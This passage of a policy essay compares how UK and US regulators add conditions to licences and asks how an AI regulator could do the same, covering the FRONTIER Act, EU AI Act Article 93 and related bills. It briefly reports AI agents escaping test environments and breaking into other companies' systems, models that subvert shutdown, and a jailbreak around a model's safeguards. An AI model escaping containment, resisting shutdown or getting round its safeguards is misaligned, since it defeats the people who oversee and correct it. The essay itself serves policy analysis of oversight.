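- By June 30, it had to post a statement on Binance.com and in the Binance apps that it was not permitted to do regulated business in the UK.
- By the same date, it had to take down its advertising and financial promotions.
- It had to confirm in writing, also by June 30, that it had taken these steps.
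- It had to preserve all its records on UK consumers, keep them in the UK and tell the FCA by July 2 where they were.

The FCA even wrote the public statement, including a line in which Binance declared itself "happy" to publish it.

The FCA gave three grounds in the notice. The firm had not used its permission for a year, as it had itself told the FCA. Its refusals to answer meant that it was failing, or likely to fail, the condition on effective supervision, and a restriction would help protect consumers. An FCA staff member made the decision, five months before the 2021 reform moved more such decisions to staff. The firm had until mid-July to make representations and 28 days to go to the Tribunal.

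A Binance spokesman told Fortune (2021) that the notice restricted the firm's permissions but did not remove them. This was legally correct, and it shows the difference between the two powers. The firm's permission still listed all its activities, but a requirement stopped it from carrying out any of them.

The firm complied with all five requirements, according to the FCA's *Consumer warning on Binance Markets Limited and the Binance Group* (2021). The ban lasted 23 months, until May 30, 2023, when the FCA cancelled the permission at the firm's request.

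The restriction kept the firm from launching a regulated business and made it harder for the group to present itself as regulated in the UK. The firm had no existing business for the restriction to stop. In August 2021, the group still appeared to be serving UK customers through Binance.com, which other group companies ran from abroad. The FCA also did not regulate trading in cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin at the time.

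While the ban was in force, another company in the group, Bifinity, agreed to lend $36 million to Eqonex, the parent of a cryptocurrency business registered with the FCA. The loan gave Bifinity contractual rights over Eqonex. The FCA had no power to vet the deal beforehand, as it acknowledges in *Recent statements by Binance and Eqonex Limited*.

The publicity may have affected Binance more than the requirements did. After the FCA's warning, Barclays, NatWest, HSBC and other large banks blocked customers' payments to the exchange, according to Forkast (2021). The FCA had not ordered this and couldn't count on banks to do it every time.

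A licensing law for AI developers would need to address the same gap. If one company in a group held the license while a foreign affiliate trained the models or ran the service, conditions on the license holder might change very little. The condition on effective supervision would help, because a regulator could act against a developer that refused to explain which affiliate did what. But the regulator could restrict the affiliate's work only if the law also covered the affiliate.

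### Why most restrictions are voluntary

Most firms accept a voluntary requirement rather than make the FCA use the procedure in section 55Y. The firm applies for a restriction on itself, and the FCA grants the application. The requirement then binds the firm, and the FCA can fine it for a breach.

The FCA's *Enforcement data* for the year to March 2026 records 321 voluntary requirements put in place that year. The FCA took own-initiative action in only 13 cases, 12 of which included a requirement, so there were about 27 voluntary requirements for each case with an imposed one. It fined only seven firms.

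The figure of 321 is the first to cover the whole FCA, so it can't be compared with earlier years. The FCA's specialist Interventions Team supported 92 of these voluntary requirements, compared with 90 the year before. There were 22 own-initiative actions in 2022/23 and 25 in 2023/24, according to WilmerHale's *What FCA's 2024 Changes Suggest For Enforcement In 2025* (2024). The number fell to 10 in 2024/25.

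In a typical voluntary case described by the FCA, an outside review found that a firm was doing too little to check its customers and monitor their transactions for signs of crime. The firm agreed to take no new clients while it fixed its controls, but continued to serve existing ones.

The requirements the FCA imposes can be much harsher. BeAccount, an electronic money company, had similar weaknesses, and the FCA was not satisfied that the company could manage the risk of criminals using its services. The FCA stopped BeAccount from providing payment and electronic money services and made it return customers' funds. BeAccount did not challenge the decision.

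A firm has several reasons to agree to a restriction. It avoids a published notice in which the FCA explains what it thinks is wrong, and it may be able to negotiate the restriction's wording. It also has little hope of winning at the Tribunal, which had never overturned an own-initiative requirement when the law firm Hickman & Rose wrote its guide to them. The FCA gets the restriction sooner and doesn't have to write a reasoned decision or defend it in court. Its guidance says it tries to agree the necessary steps with the firm "in the vast majority of cases".

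Sometimes an imposed requirement also helps the firm. Suppose a broker has promised to send its spare cash to its parent company every month, and the FCA wants it to keep the money for customers' claims. The broker may be willing, but stopping the payments could breach its contract. A formal requirement makes it easier for the broker to refuse its parent, and the guidance lists this kind of help as a reason to use the formal powers.

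### Whether the consent is real

Lawyers and compliance advisers often object that these requirements aren't really voluntary. According to IQ-EQ, which provides services to investment firms, the FCA typically sets out the terms it wants and gives the firm a short deadline. The law firm WilmerHale points out that in many cases the FCA can and will impose a requirement if the firm doesn't agree to one. Nikki Bennett, an industry executive, makes the same complaint in *There is nothing voluntary about the FCA’s voluntary requirements* (Browne, 2024).

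A firm that drops its objections under this kind of pressure may also give up its protections. The FCA doesn't have to give its reasons in a supervisory notice, and nobody outside the case has to consider whether the evidence justifies the restriction. The FCA could therefore get a firm to accept terms that the regulator would struggle to defend before the Tribunal.

A restriction can stay on the public Register after a firm has met its terms, as a complaint decided in 2024 shows. The firm had accepted a voluntary requirement in November 2021 and done everything it required. In February 2022, the FCA told the firm it had nothing more to do, but neither removed the requirement from the Register nor told the firm to apply for its removal. The Financial Regulators Complaints Commissioner (2024), who reviews complaints against the FCA, upheld this part of the complaint and found that the FCA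 appeared to have no consistent written policy on voluntary requirements. Different departments might therefore treat firms differently. Frost reports in *Commissioner flags 'inconsistent' FCA restrictions process* that the commissioner, Rachel Kent, called the situation "clearly unsatisfactory".

A firm can refuse to agree to a requirement. To impose it, the FCA must then issue a first supervisory notice with its reasons, and the firm gets all the rights in section 55Y. A firm that has agreed can later apply to have the requirement varied. To refuse that application, the FCA must first issue a warning notice and consider the firm's response, and the firm can take the final decision to the Tribunal. This gives the firm more protection than an NRC confirmatory order does.

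The right to challenge a requirement protects large firms better than small ones. If the FCA imposes a requirement with immediate effect, a small firm may run out of money before anyone hears its challenge. Few firms of any size bring one. In the year to March 2026, three firms made written representations against a first supervisory notice, the FCA then issued two second supervisory notices, and no firm went to the Tribunal.

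The largest AI developers would be able to refuse, so they would need less protection from pressure to consent. The public would still learn less from a private agreement, as it does from the NRC's mediated orders. A regulator could fix much of this by publishing its reasons for every voluntary restriction and setting a date to review it.

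## When a regulator adds conditions instead of fining or suspending

The NRC and the FCA can each fine a company, restrict it or stop it from operating, and their staff use judgment to choose. A fine makes breaking the rules more expensive but leaves the company to work out what to change, while a license condition specifies the change.

A chemical plant might save $2 million a year by neglecting its gas detectors. If inspectors catch the neglect about one year in four, a $5 million fine costs the plant an average of $1.25 million a year, so neglect still pays. The fine would have to exceed $8 million to change that. The regulator could instead require the plant to test every detector monthly and send in the results. It would still need to penalize violations of this condition, but inspectors would know exactly what to look for and could catch a lapse within weeks. A suspension would remove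 the danger at once but would also stop production, which might include chlorine for a city's drinking water.

A very large fine can also take money that a company needs for safety. In its Enforcement Policy, the NRC (2019) aims to avoid fines that would impair safe operation or put a company out of business. Some conditions also put financial pressure on a company, as the Federal Reserve's cap on Wells Fargo's assets did.

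### The enforcement pyramid

The best-known theory of how regulators should choose a response to noncompliance is the enforcement pyramid. The example in Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992) has six layers, which from bottom to top are persuasion, a warning letter, a civil penalty, criminal prosecution, suspension of the license, and revocation. The bottom layer is the widest because the regulator should use it most. The example has no layer for changing a license, but Ayres and Braithwaite expect the layers to vary between industries. New conditions would fit just below suspension.

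The regulator starts with persuasion, moves to tougher measures if the company doesn't cooperate, and eases them once it does. Game theorists call this strategy tit-for-tat. Ayres and Braithwaite take part of their argument from John Scholz, who modeled regulation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side can gain by exploiting the other but both lose if they both try. A company saves money by cheating a lenient regulator, and a regulator can get more out of a cooperative company by being strict. If the company cheats and the regulator is strict, they end up in court, which leaves both worse off than cooperating. When they deal with each other repeatedly, the company knows that cheating now will bring strict treatment later, and that complying again will end it.

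The other part of the argument comes from Braithwaite's interviews with executives and observations of inspections, including many at nursing homes. Some managers cared only about profit. Others did costly things for their residents even when they faced almost no legal risk, and the same person could behave either way on different days. Threatening conscientious managers caused resentment, while endless persuasion let cynical ones keep breaking the rules. An inspector often can't tell which kind of manager they have, so it makes sense to start gently and get tougher with those who take advantage.

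Ayres and Braithwaite also cite an estimate by Chester Bowles, who worked on US price controls during the Second World War. Bowles thought 20 percent of firms would obey any rule, 5 percent would try to evade it, and the other 75 percent would obey if the threat to the dishonest 5 percent was credible.

Milder sanctions matter because a threat to revoke a license over a minor breach isn't credible. In its toolkit for inspectors, the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, recommends checking that the mildest sanctions are light enough to use and that the harshest outweigh what a company could gain by breaking the rules.

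If a regulator can't credibly threaten to suspend or revoke a license, a company may treat each fine as a running cost. It may also drag out negotiations, because delay saves money if the penalties don't grow. And some companies don't respond to financial incentives at all. Regulators told Braithwaite about nursing home owners who so resented government orders that they let the government close their homes rather than comply. A regulator can deal with such an owner only by taking away their ability to operate.

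Ayres and Braithwaite predict that a harsher top sanction will make everyday regulation gentler. An earlier study of 96 Australian agencies by Braithwaite and colleagues found a group that had enormous powers, such as taking over banks or stopping production on oil rigs, but hardly ever used them. This fits the prediction, but the study couldn't measure whether these agencies achieved their goals. Some may have left their powers unused because they were too close to the industries they regulated.

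Tit-for-tat also works badly in a single encounter, because a company that never expects to meet the regulator again has no reason to fear escalation. AI developers would normally expect to deal with a regulator for years. But a developer that thought its next model would put it permanently ahead of its competitors might treat that model as its last encounter with the regulator and cheat.

### Does escalation work?

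The strongest quantitative evidence comes from the enforcement of US air pollution rules. Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer studied how the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) treats repeat offenders in *Escalation of Scrutiny* (2020). The EPA can classify a plant as a "high priority violator", which brings more inspections and larger fines.

The working paper that preceded the article (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer 2018) describes what this meant for a Texas oil refinery. In 2011, a wrongly closed valve caused a leak of benzene and other pollutants, and the refinery became a high priority violator. When it had another small release in 2012, the fine was double those for similar earlier releases. The extra scrutiny ended in 2013, when the EPA lifted the classification after the refinery had made two investments in pollution control, including better emissions monitoring.

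The data covered nearly every US plant in the most polluting industries from 2007 to 2013, with more than 2.3 million quarterly observations. Blundell and colleagues used the timing of plants' investments to estimate how much fines, inspections and the classification itself cost them. They then simulated what plants would do if fines no longer escalated. With the same total fines, pollution damage would rise by 164 percent. Keeping the damage constant would require 519 percent more in fines.

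These figures depend on the assumptions of a model of plants' behavior and don't come from an experiment. They are also better evidence about escalation in general than about license conditions, although the extra inspections resemble the closer oversight that a condition might impose. The working paper has two other results that matter for designing a pyramid. Being a high priority violator cost the average plant as much as a fine of $10,900 a quarter, perhaps because of the damage to its reputation, and making the fines escalate even faster would have done little to reduce pollution.

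Results from other industries are mixed. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (4)* (2020) summarizes a systematic review that found 24 direct assessments of responsive regulation, the broader approach that includes the pyramid. It did better than the alternatives in eight and worse in six. In the other ten, it made no clear difference or the result depended heavily on factors such as how individual regulators applied it. Escalation worked better when companies dealt with the regulator repeatedly and believed it would follow through. It could backfire when companies didn't understand the process and saw it as bullying.

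Regulators may not often follow the theory. In *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, Nielsen and Parker measured how businesses perceived an agency's reactions during investigations and found little sign of tit-for-tat. Where it occurred, they found slight evidence that it changed what businesses did and no evidence that it changed their attitudes.

Detection may matter more than the size of the sanction. Braithwaite and Makkai, in *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, interviewed 410 chief executives of small nursing home organizations and compared their answers with compliance records. Executives who thought a breach was likely to be detected complied somewhat more, but the likelihood and severity of punishment made no measurable difference. An AI company with billions of dollars at stake may calculate more carefully than a small nursing home.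 Even so, the finding favors conditions such as regular test reports, which help the regulator see what a company is doing, over conditions that only burden the company.

### How to judge a breach

When the NRC assesses a breach, it considers the actual harm, the potential harm, whether the breach interfered with the NRC's oversight, and whether it was willful. The NRC listed no change to these factors when it revised its policy in February 2026.

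It then assigns many breaches a severity level from I, the worst, to IV. A backup generator shows how the levels differ. If the generator fails during an emergency in which it was supposed to prevent a serious accident, the breach could be level I. If inspectors find that it would have failed at any time over many months, level II is more likely, and a few days might make it level III. A lapse with almost no potential for harm is level IV. (The NRC rates most breaches at reactors on a separate color scale, but it uses severity levels for those that cause actual harm, obstruct oversight or are willful.)

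A regulator decides how far up the pyramid to go partly by how serious the breach is, but it also needs to know whether a condition would work. Several factors that the FCA and the NRC consider help it judge whether one would.

One factor is whether the company can correct the fault. The FCA considers the steps needed to correct a breach and what the firm has already done. The NRC often doesn't cite a company for a level IV breach if the company fixes it within a reasonable time. A condition is most useful when the company could fix the fault but hasn't.

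The company's record shows whether it is likely to fix the fault on its own. Under the NRC's policy, a breach can count as repetitive if the company's fix for an earlier breach should have prevented it. A repetitive breach is a good reason to replace a general promise to improve with a specific condition.

A condition also depends on the company's candor, because the regulator usually relies on the company for much of its information. The FCA distinguishes deliberate attempts to mislead it from honest mistakes. The NRC treats both deliberate breaches and careless disregard for the rules as willful. It also considers how senior the person involved was and whether anyone gained from the breach.

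If harm could happen quickly, the condition should take effect immediately. The regulator must also be able to check compliance, since it would otherwise have to rely on the licensee's word. Neither agency lists this requirement as a separate factor, but both take breaches that obstruct oversight seriously.

### Three breaches by an AI developer

Suppose a law requires frontier AI developers to hold a continuing license, and a developer with no previous breaches does one of the following.

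- It reports an incident late. During a test, one of its AI agents broke into another company's server. The developer had 15 days to tell the regulator but took 25, and by then it had fixed the fault.
- It skips a test. To meet a launch date, it releases a model to paying customers without testing whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. It admits this when the regulator asks.
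- It trains a model in secret. The developer must report any training run above 10^26 FLOP. It uses 3 × 10^26 and records the work as several smaller projects, until an employee tells the regulator.

| | Late report | Skipped test | Secret training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity | Low, if the delay harmed nobody | Unknown until someone runs the test | Unknown, and possibly very high |
| Can the developer correct it? | Yes, and it mostly has | Yes, by running the test | Only partly, because the model exists |
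| Candor | Good, though slow | Poor at first, then better | Very poor |
| Speed of harm | The incident is over | Possibly fast, because customers have the model | Possibly fast, if staff are using the model |
| Can the regulator check a fix? | Yes, from the dates of later reports | Yes, from the test results | Not from the developer's own records |
| Likely response | A warning or a small fine | Conditions with immediate effect, and a fine | Suspension of work on the model, a large fine, then conditions |

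The late report calls for the mildest response. When a company fails to report something, the NRC bases the severity of the violation on what the company should have reported, and it may lower the severity if the report was late rather than missing. The violation would be more serious if the delay had left other companies exposed to the same attack. A third late report in a year would suggest that the developer has no reliable way of noticing and reporting incidents. The regulator could then require the developer to keep someone on call for incidents and to give inspectors access to its incident log.

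The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission doesn't normally cite a company for failing to report something it didn't know about. An AI regulator that copied this rule would need to require developers to monitor for incidents, because developers could otherwise avoid citations by not monitoring.

The case for new conditions is clearest when a developer has deliberately skipped a required safety test. A fine alone would leave customers using a model whose dangers nobody knows. The regulator could give the developer two weeks to run the test and require it to block risky biology requests until the results are in. It could also forbid new releases until it has confirmed that the developer completed the required tests. The regulator could relax these terms if the results were good, and would have grounds to suspend access to the model if they were bad. Because the skipping was deliberate, a fine should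 also take away what the developer gained by launching early. All this assumes that the developer hasn't published the model's weights.

Conditions alone are a poor response to the secret training run, because the developer has already falsified the records a regulator would use to check them. The regulator should first stop further training and all use of the model, and order the developer to preserve the weights and training logs so that outside inspectors can reconstruct what happened. If the regulator later allows work to resume, it should set conditions it can check with evidence the developer doesn't control, such as the data center operator's records of chip use. The developer's older models could stay available throughout, so hospitals and businesses that depend on them wouldn't lose service.

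An honest mistake with the same threshold deserves much milder treatment. A developer might plan a run of 0.95 × 10^26 FLOP, exceed the threshold during fine-tuning and report the breach as soon as it noticed. That would look more like the late report, and a warning might be enough.

### When one breach may be too many

Escalation depends on the regulator getting another chance. If a secretly trained model could help someone start a pandemic, or escape the developer's control, a promise to be tougher after the next breach offers little protection.

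But a regulator doesn't have to start at the bottom of the pyramid. The NRC can demand a shutdown after a single breach if the plant no longer provides adequate protection, or if the breach casts serious doubt on the company's ability to provide it. A condition that takes effect immediately can also work as a partial suspension, stopping one training run or all internal use of one model while the rest of the business continues. The regulator might impose this sooner than a full suspension because a mistake would hurt fewer people. It still can't act before it knows about the breach, so preventing a disaster on the first breach depends on inspecting training runs in progress.

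## Powers over AI developers in current laws and bills

An AI regulator would need a law that let it set new terms for one developer after work had begun in order to stop a single training run or demand one missing test. The state laws in California, New York and Illinois don't give this power. The EU AI Act does, within limits, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would do so in an emergency. A bill drafted by Anthropic would require the government to go to court first, while one from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar would pause advanced AI work until a new agency had rules for reviewing it.

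### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing something on the bill's list, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

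An order can restrict a model's use by particular people, for particular purposes or through particular channels, without switching the whole model off. The restriction can depend on whether the developer has "specified safeguards or security measures" in place, which makes it very similar to a license condition. If a released model turned out to give working instructions for a nerve agent, the Secretary could bar the public from using it for chemistry until a filter reliably blocked such requests. Vetted laboratories could keep their access, and customers who use the model to write software might not notice any change.

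Every order must describe the source of the risk, set a timeline for compliance and state the criteria for lifting the restriction. If the developer could remove the risk, the order must also describe the corrective action. However, the Secretary can only order a suspension or restriction, so the developer could leave the model switched off instead of taking that action. The NRC, by contrast, can order a reactor operator to make a repair or repeat a test.

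The rules for ending an order are better than the FCA's. The Secretary must lift a restriction once the developer meets the stated criteria or the risk is no longer imminent, and must answer a developer's application within 14 days. Under these rules, the British firm whose restriction stayed on the public Register after it had met every requirement would have had a clear remedy.

The bill also addresses the problem that the FCA had with Binance's foreign affiliates. An emergency order would bind the developer's affiliates and successors, and anyone who knew about the order and worked with them to continue the restricted activity.

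Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, the order would also apply to any version of the model that someone makes by changing its weights, for example by fine-tuning it or merging it with another model. It would cover later models trained in substantial part on the restricted model's outputs too, so a developer couldn't escape the order by training a replacement to imitate the original. An unconnected company that had already downloaded the weights could probably avoid the order, because it would bind the company only if the company acted together with the developer.

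### How long an order lasts and who reviews it

The Secretary would have to start with a provisional order, which needs less evidence, and could then replace it with a final one.

| | Provisional order | Final order |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | A preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk | A full written finding, with a technical assessment if the Secretary has published relevant methods |
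| Duration | Up to 45 days | 90 days, renewable on a new finding |
| Main review | An expedited hearing at the Commerce Department | A federal district court in Washington, DC |
| Disclosure | A copy to Congress within three days | A copy to Congress within three days, and a public version with any redactions |

Before issuing a provisional order, the Secretary must normally warn the developer and give it a chance to respond and fix the problem. If the danger leaves no time, the Secretary can act first but must explain why in writing and offer that chance promptly afterward. Either kind of order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it.

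The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and rule. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. A developer that asks on the tenth day might get its ruling on day 40, which leaves the Secretary five days to issue a final order. The provisional order lapses on day 45 even if the Secretary hasn't ruled, and the Secretary can't issue another one without materially different facts.

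Courts can't review a provisional order until there is a final one, except on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. A judge can then set the final order aside if it is unlawful or "arbitrary" and "capricious". Under the latter standard, US courts consider whether an agency acted reasonably, rather than deciding the question afresh. The restriction stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

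These limits suit an emergency but make the power hard to use when repairs are slow. The NRC gave Entergy a year to install backup power for the Indian Point sirens. Keeping a FRONTIER Act restriction in force for a year would take a provisional order, a final order and three renewals, and each renewal would need a new finding that the risk was still imminent. If a developer were rebuilding the security of its data centers, it might make them just safe enough after six months that the risk was no longer imminent, and the restriction could not be renewed even though half the work remained.

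Breaking an order would carry a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic sponsor, section 8 would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A president couldn't act on that risk under another law with fewer safeguards.

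### Breaches short of an emergency

Section 8's usefulness after a breach would depend heavily on the meaning of "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this requires the risk to exist now, even if the disaster might be a year away. A model that could help someone make a pandemic virus would arguably pose such a risk as soon as customers had access to it. But developers' lawyers would argue for the ordinary meaning of "imminent", and a court might agree.

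Even on the broad reading, the Secretary has to find a danger of mass casualties or enormous damage, and breaking the rules isn't enough. The NRC and the FCA both have a much lower threshold for acting.

Under the bill, a developer that reported a critical safety incident late would face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The bill allows 72 hours for such a report, so one that arrived ten days after the deadline could cost the developer $10 million. That seems adequate for a first offense. If the developer kept reporting late, however, the Commerce Department could not require it to keep someone on call or open its incident log to inspectors.

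The skipped biological weapons test is harder to address. Large developers would have to follow their own published safety frameworks, so skipping a test promised there would be a breach. The Attorney General could sue for up to $1 million a day and ask a judge for an injunction "ensuring compliance". The judge could then order the developer to run the test, but probably couldn't add restrictions found in neither the law nor the framework. If launching a month early brought in $200 million, thirty days of penalties for one violation would take back at most $30 million.

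To restrict biology questions in the meantime, the Secretary would have to find that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Because the developer had breached its duty to test for that risk, the Secretary would lack the best evidence for an order. The Secretary could still make a preliminary determination from other evidence, such as results from similar models, and use the 45 days to get the test done. If the developer objected that this evidence was insufficient, its own failure to test would weaken the objection.

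Secret training would raise the same difficulty, because falsified records would hide what the model could do. The government could seek penalties if the developer failed to publish the required reports, but it would need separate evidence of danger to stop work on the model.

The bill gives the government one power to impose a new duty on a single company when there is no emergency. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official, could at any time require a very large developer to obtain an extra review from an independent verification organization, an outside assessor licensed by the government. The review could check whether the developer had carried out earlier recommendations, or examine how risk had changed after an incident. A developer that refused would face a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

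This comes closest to the NRC's practice, but it applies only to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years. It produces information and recommendations. The bill requires the developer to answer the recommendations in writing within 14 days, but doesn't expressly require the developer to adopt them.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, similarly complains that the government would see a great deal but could act only on large events. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require no actual harm. If an AI agent broke out of its test environment, its developer would probably have to report a loss of control within three days. But unless the report revealed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary would have no power to restrict the agent.

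A developer might still accept extra terms in a settlement to avoid a trial. But it would have less reason to do so than a reactor operator in mediation, because the Commerce Department couldn't impose the terms if the talks failed. The simplest fix would be to let the Under Secretary impose temporary safeguards after a serious breach, with the hearing and exit rules already in section 8.

### The bill's progress in Congress

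Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan introduced the bill on July 23, 2026. The House sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pressed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July.

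Trahan also asked the Energy and Commerce Committee to take up the bill and called the existing federal approach "ad hoc, opaque and blunt" (Whitford, 2026, *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House*). By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senators Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz and Majority Leader John Thune were working on a rival bill, which Semafor described before its text was public.

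The FRONTIER Act had not become law by early December, and its sponsors may have changed it since July. The July text would stop states from placing new duties on developers in transparency, auditing and incident reporting. It also appears to block state rules that make a developer get approval before training or releasing a model, so it might prevent a state from creating its own licensing system with conditions it could tighten. The bill described in a summary that Trahan published on November 19 would let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

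### Anthropic's bill and the courts

In June 2026, Anthropic asked Congress to give the government legal authority to block or delay deployments that pose catastrophic risks (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also recommends published safety frameworks, regular risk reports and independent evaluators. The bill that the company later circulated privately in Congress, which Politico published on October 16, seems to give the government less power. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), officials could block a model only by proving to a court that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

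There is a good argument for requiring a judge's approval before a restriction takes effect. A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could keep a company's main product off the market for 45 days before any judge examined the evidence. An official might misread a test result, or want to punish a company whose executives had criticized the president. A judge could catch either problem before the company lost customers to a competitor.

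The argument against requiring officials to go to court is that they would have to build a case while the danger continued, then explain it to a judge who may know little about AI. The delay can be short when the danger is obvious, because US courts can issue temporary restraining orders within a day or two. It would be longer when experts disagreed about the test results, which is likely to be common with new models.

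Court control also makes terms harder to adjust. If the FCA had needed a judge's approval for each change to its restrictions on Wirecard's UK company, customers might have waited longer to regain access to their accounts. A sensible compromise would let an official act at once but require a judge's approval within a week or so for the restriction to continue. This would give developers an early check on political misuse without making the government prove its whole case before acting.

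### Pausing first and approving later

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House) is based on the premise that advanced AI work should stop until the government is ready to supervise it. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reported that the bill was launched on September 23 and would create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence.

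*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, describes a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and systems that show listed "precursor" traits. Other advanced development would pause until the responsible department had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The department would also monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands or carry out unauthorized cyberattacks.

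Supervised removal would be a specific demand on one developer after work had begun, and as the summary describes it, it wouldn't require an imminent catastrophe. If reviewers found that a half-trained model evaded attempts to shut it down, the department could oversee retraining and check whether the behavior was gone. The department might also attach conditions when it approves a model after review, such as allowing use inside the company but not public release. But the summary leaves out whether it could do so, whether it could change the conditions later, and how a developer could challenge them.

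The penalties would make it difficult to correct small violations. A company that tried to violate or get around the pause or the bans would face the "corporate death penalty", and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. A developer that secretly trained a superintelligence might deserve those penalties, but one that slightly exceeded a limit through a counting error would not, and prosecutors would probably hesitate to destroy a company over such an error. An explicit power to add conditions would give the department a way to respond to these smaller violations.

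### Article 93 of the EU AI Act

The European Commission already has a power of this kind over companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce Article 93 of the EU AI Act, which lets it request three kinds of measures from an individual company:

- It can ask the company to comply with its duties on documentation, copyright and legal representation in the EU.
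- It can ask for steps to reduce a risk if its own evaluation of the model has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk from the most capable models.
- It can ask the company to restrict the model's availability on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it.

If a company refuses a request, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €50 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €1.5 billion.

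Article 93 doesn't require an imminent catastrophe, so the Commission could intervene earlier than the US Secretary of Commerce under section 8. It could ask for better filters on a model with a serious weakness even if nobody expected an attack soon, though it would normally have to identify the weakness in an evaluation first. The first kind of request under Article 93 doesn't cover the separate duties to test the most capable models, report their serious incidents and keep them secure. The Commission could fine a company for skipping a biological weapons test, but it would need its own findings before requesting new safeguards.

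The article sets no such requirement for the third kind of request, even though it is the harshest. The Commission can ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model wherever this is "necessary and appropriate". General EU law still requires the Commission to act proportionately, so it would struggle to defend a withdrawal when a better filter would have been enough.

Before requesting anything, the Commission can hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company then offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the company's commitments binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. For example, a company might promise to delay a feature until an outside laboratory has tested it. A commitment made binding in this way closely resembles an NRC confirmatory order.

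Those terms may be harder to enforce, because Article 101 lists failure to comply with a requested measure as a ground for a fine but doesn't separately list breaking a commitment. The Commission could probably respond by formally requesting the promised measure or by fining the company for the underlying breach. Either would take longer than fining the company for breaking its commitment.

The Commission will base much of its everyday supervision on a voluntary Code of Practice that sets out how companies can meet their duties. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the Commission intends to focus on whether signatories follow the code and to treat them with "increased trust". OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code. A signatory that departed from it would be an obvious candidate for a structured dialogue, because the talks could start from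 what the company had promised.

The Commission's dealings with the two companies began after each disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other organizations' systems. By mid-October 2026, the Commission had asked both companies how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On December 4, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as early as that month. Questions and investigations don't impose new terms on either company, but they could provide evidence for an Article 93 request.

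The companies may have a defense, because the Act exempts some research and testing done before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the tests in which the agents escaped. If those lawyers are right, the Commission could still demand safeguards for the models the companies sell in Europe, but it might have no power over how they run future tests.

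## The US order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026

The US Commerce Department sent a letter that took two of Anthropic's models off the market seven weeks before the European Commission could enforce Article 93. It used export-control law, which is meant to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign adversaries. Anthropic held no license that the department could tighten, and nobody formally found that it had broken a rule, so the case is a comparison with license conditions rather than an example of them. But Anthropic made promises to get its models back on the market, and many NRC and FCA cases end in roughly the same way.

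### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans, went to a small group of organizations for defensive work. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block requests that look like hacking.

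On the evening of June 11, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026) reports that the White House asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review the problem, and that the NSA replied that it believed users could remove the safeguards.

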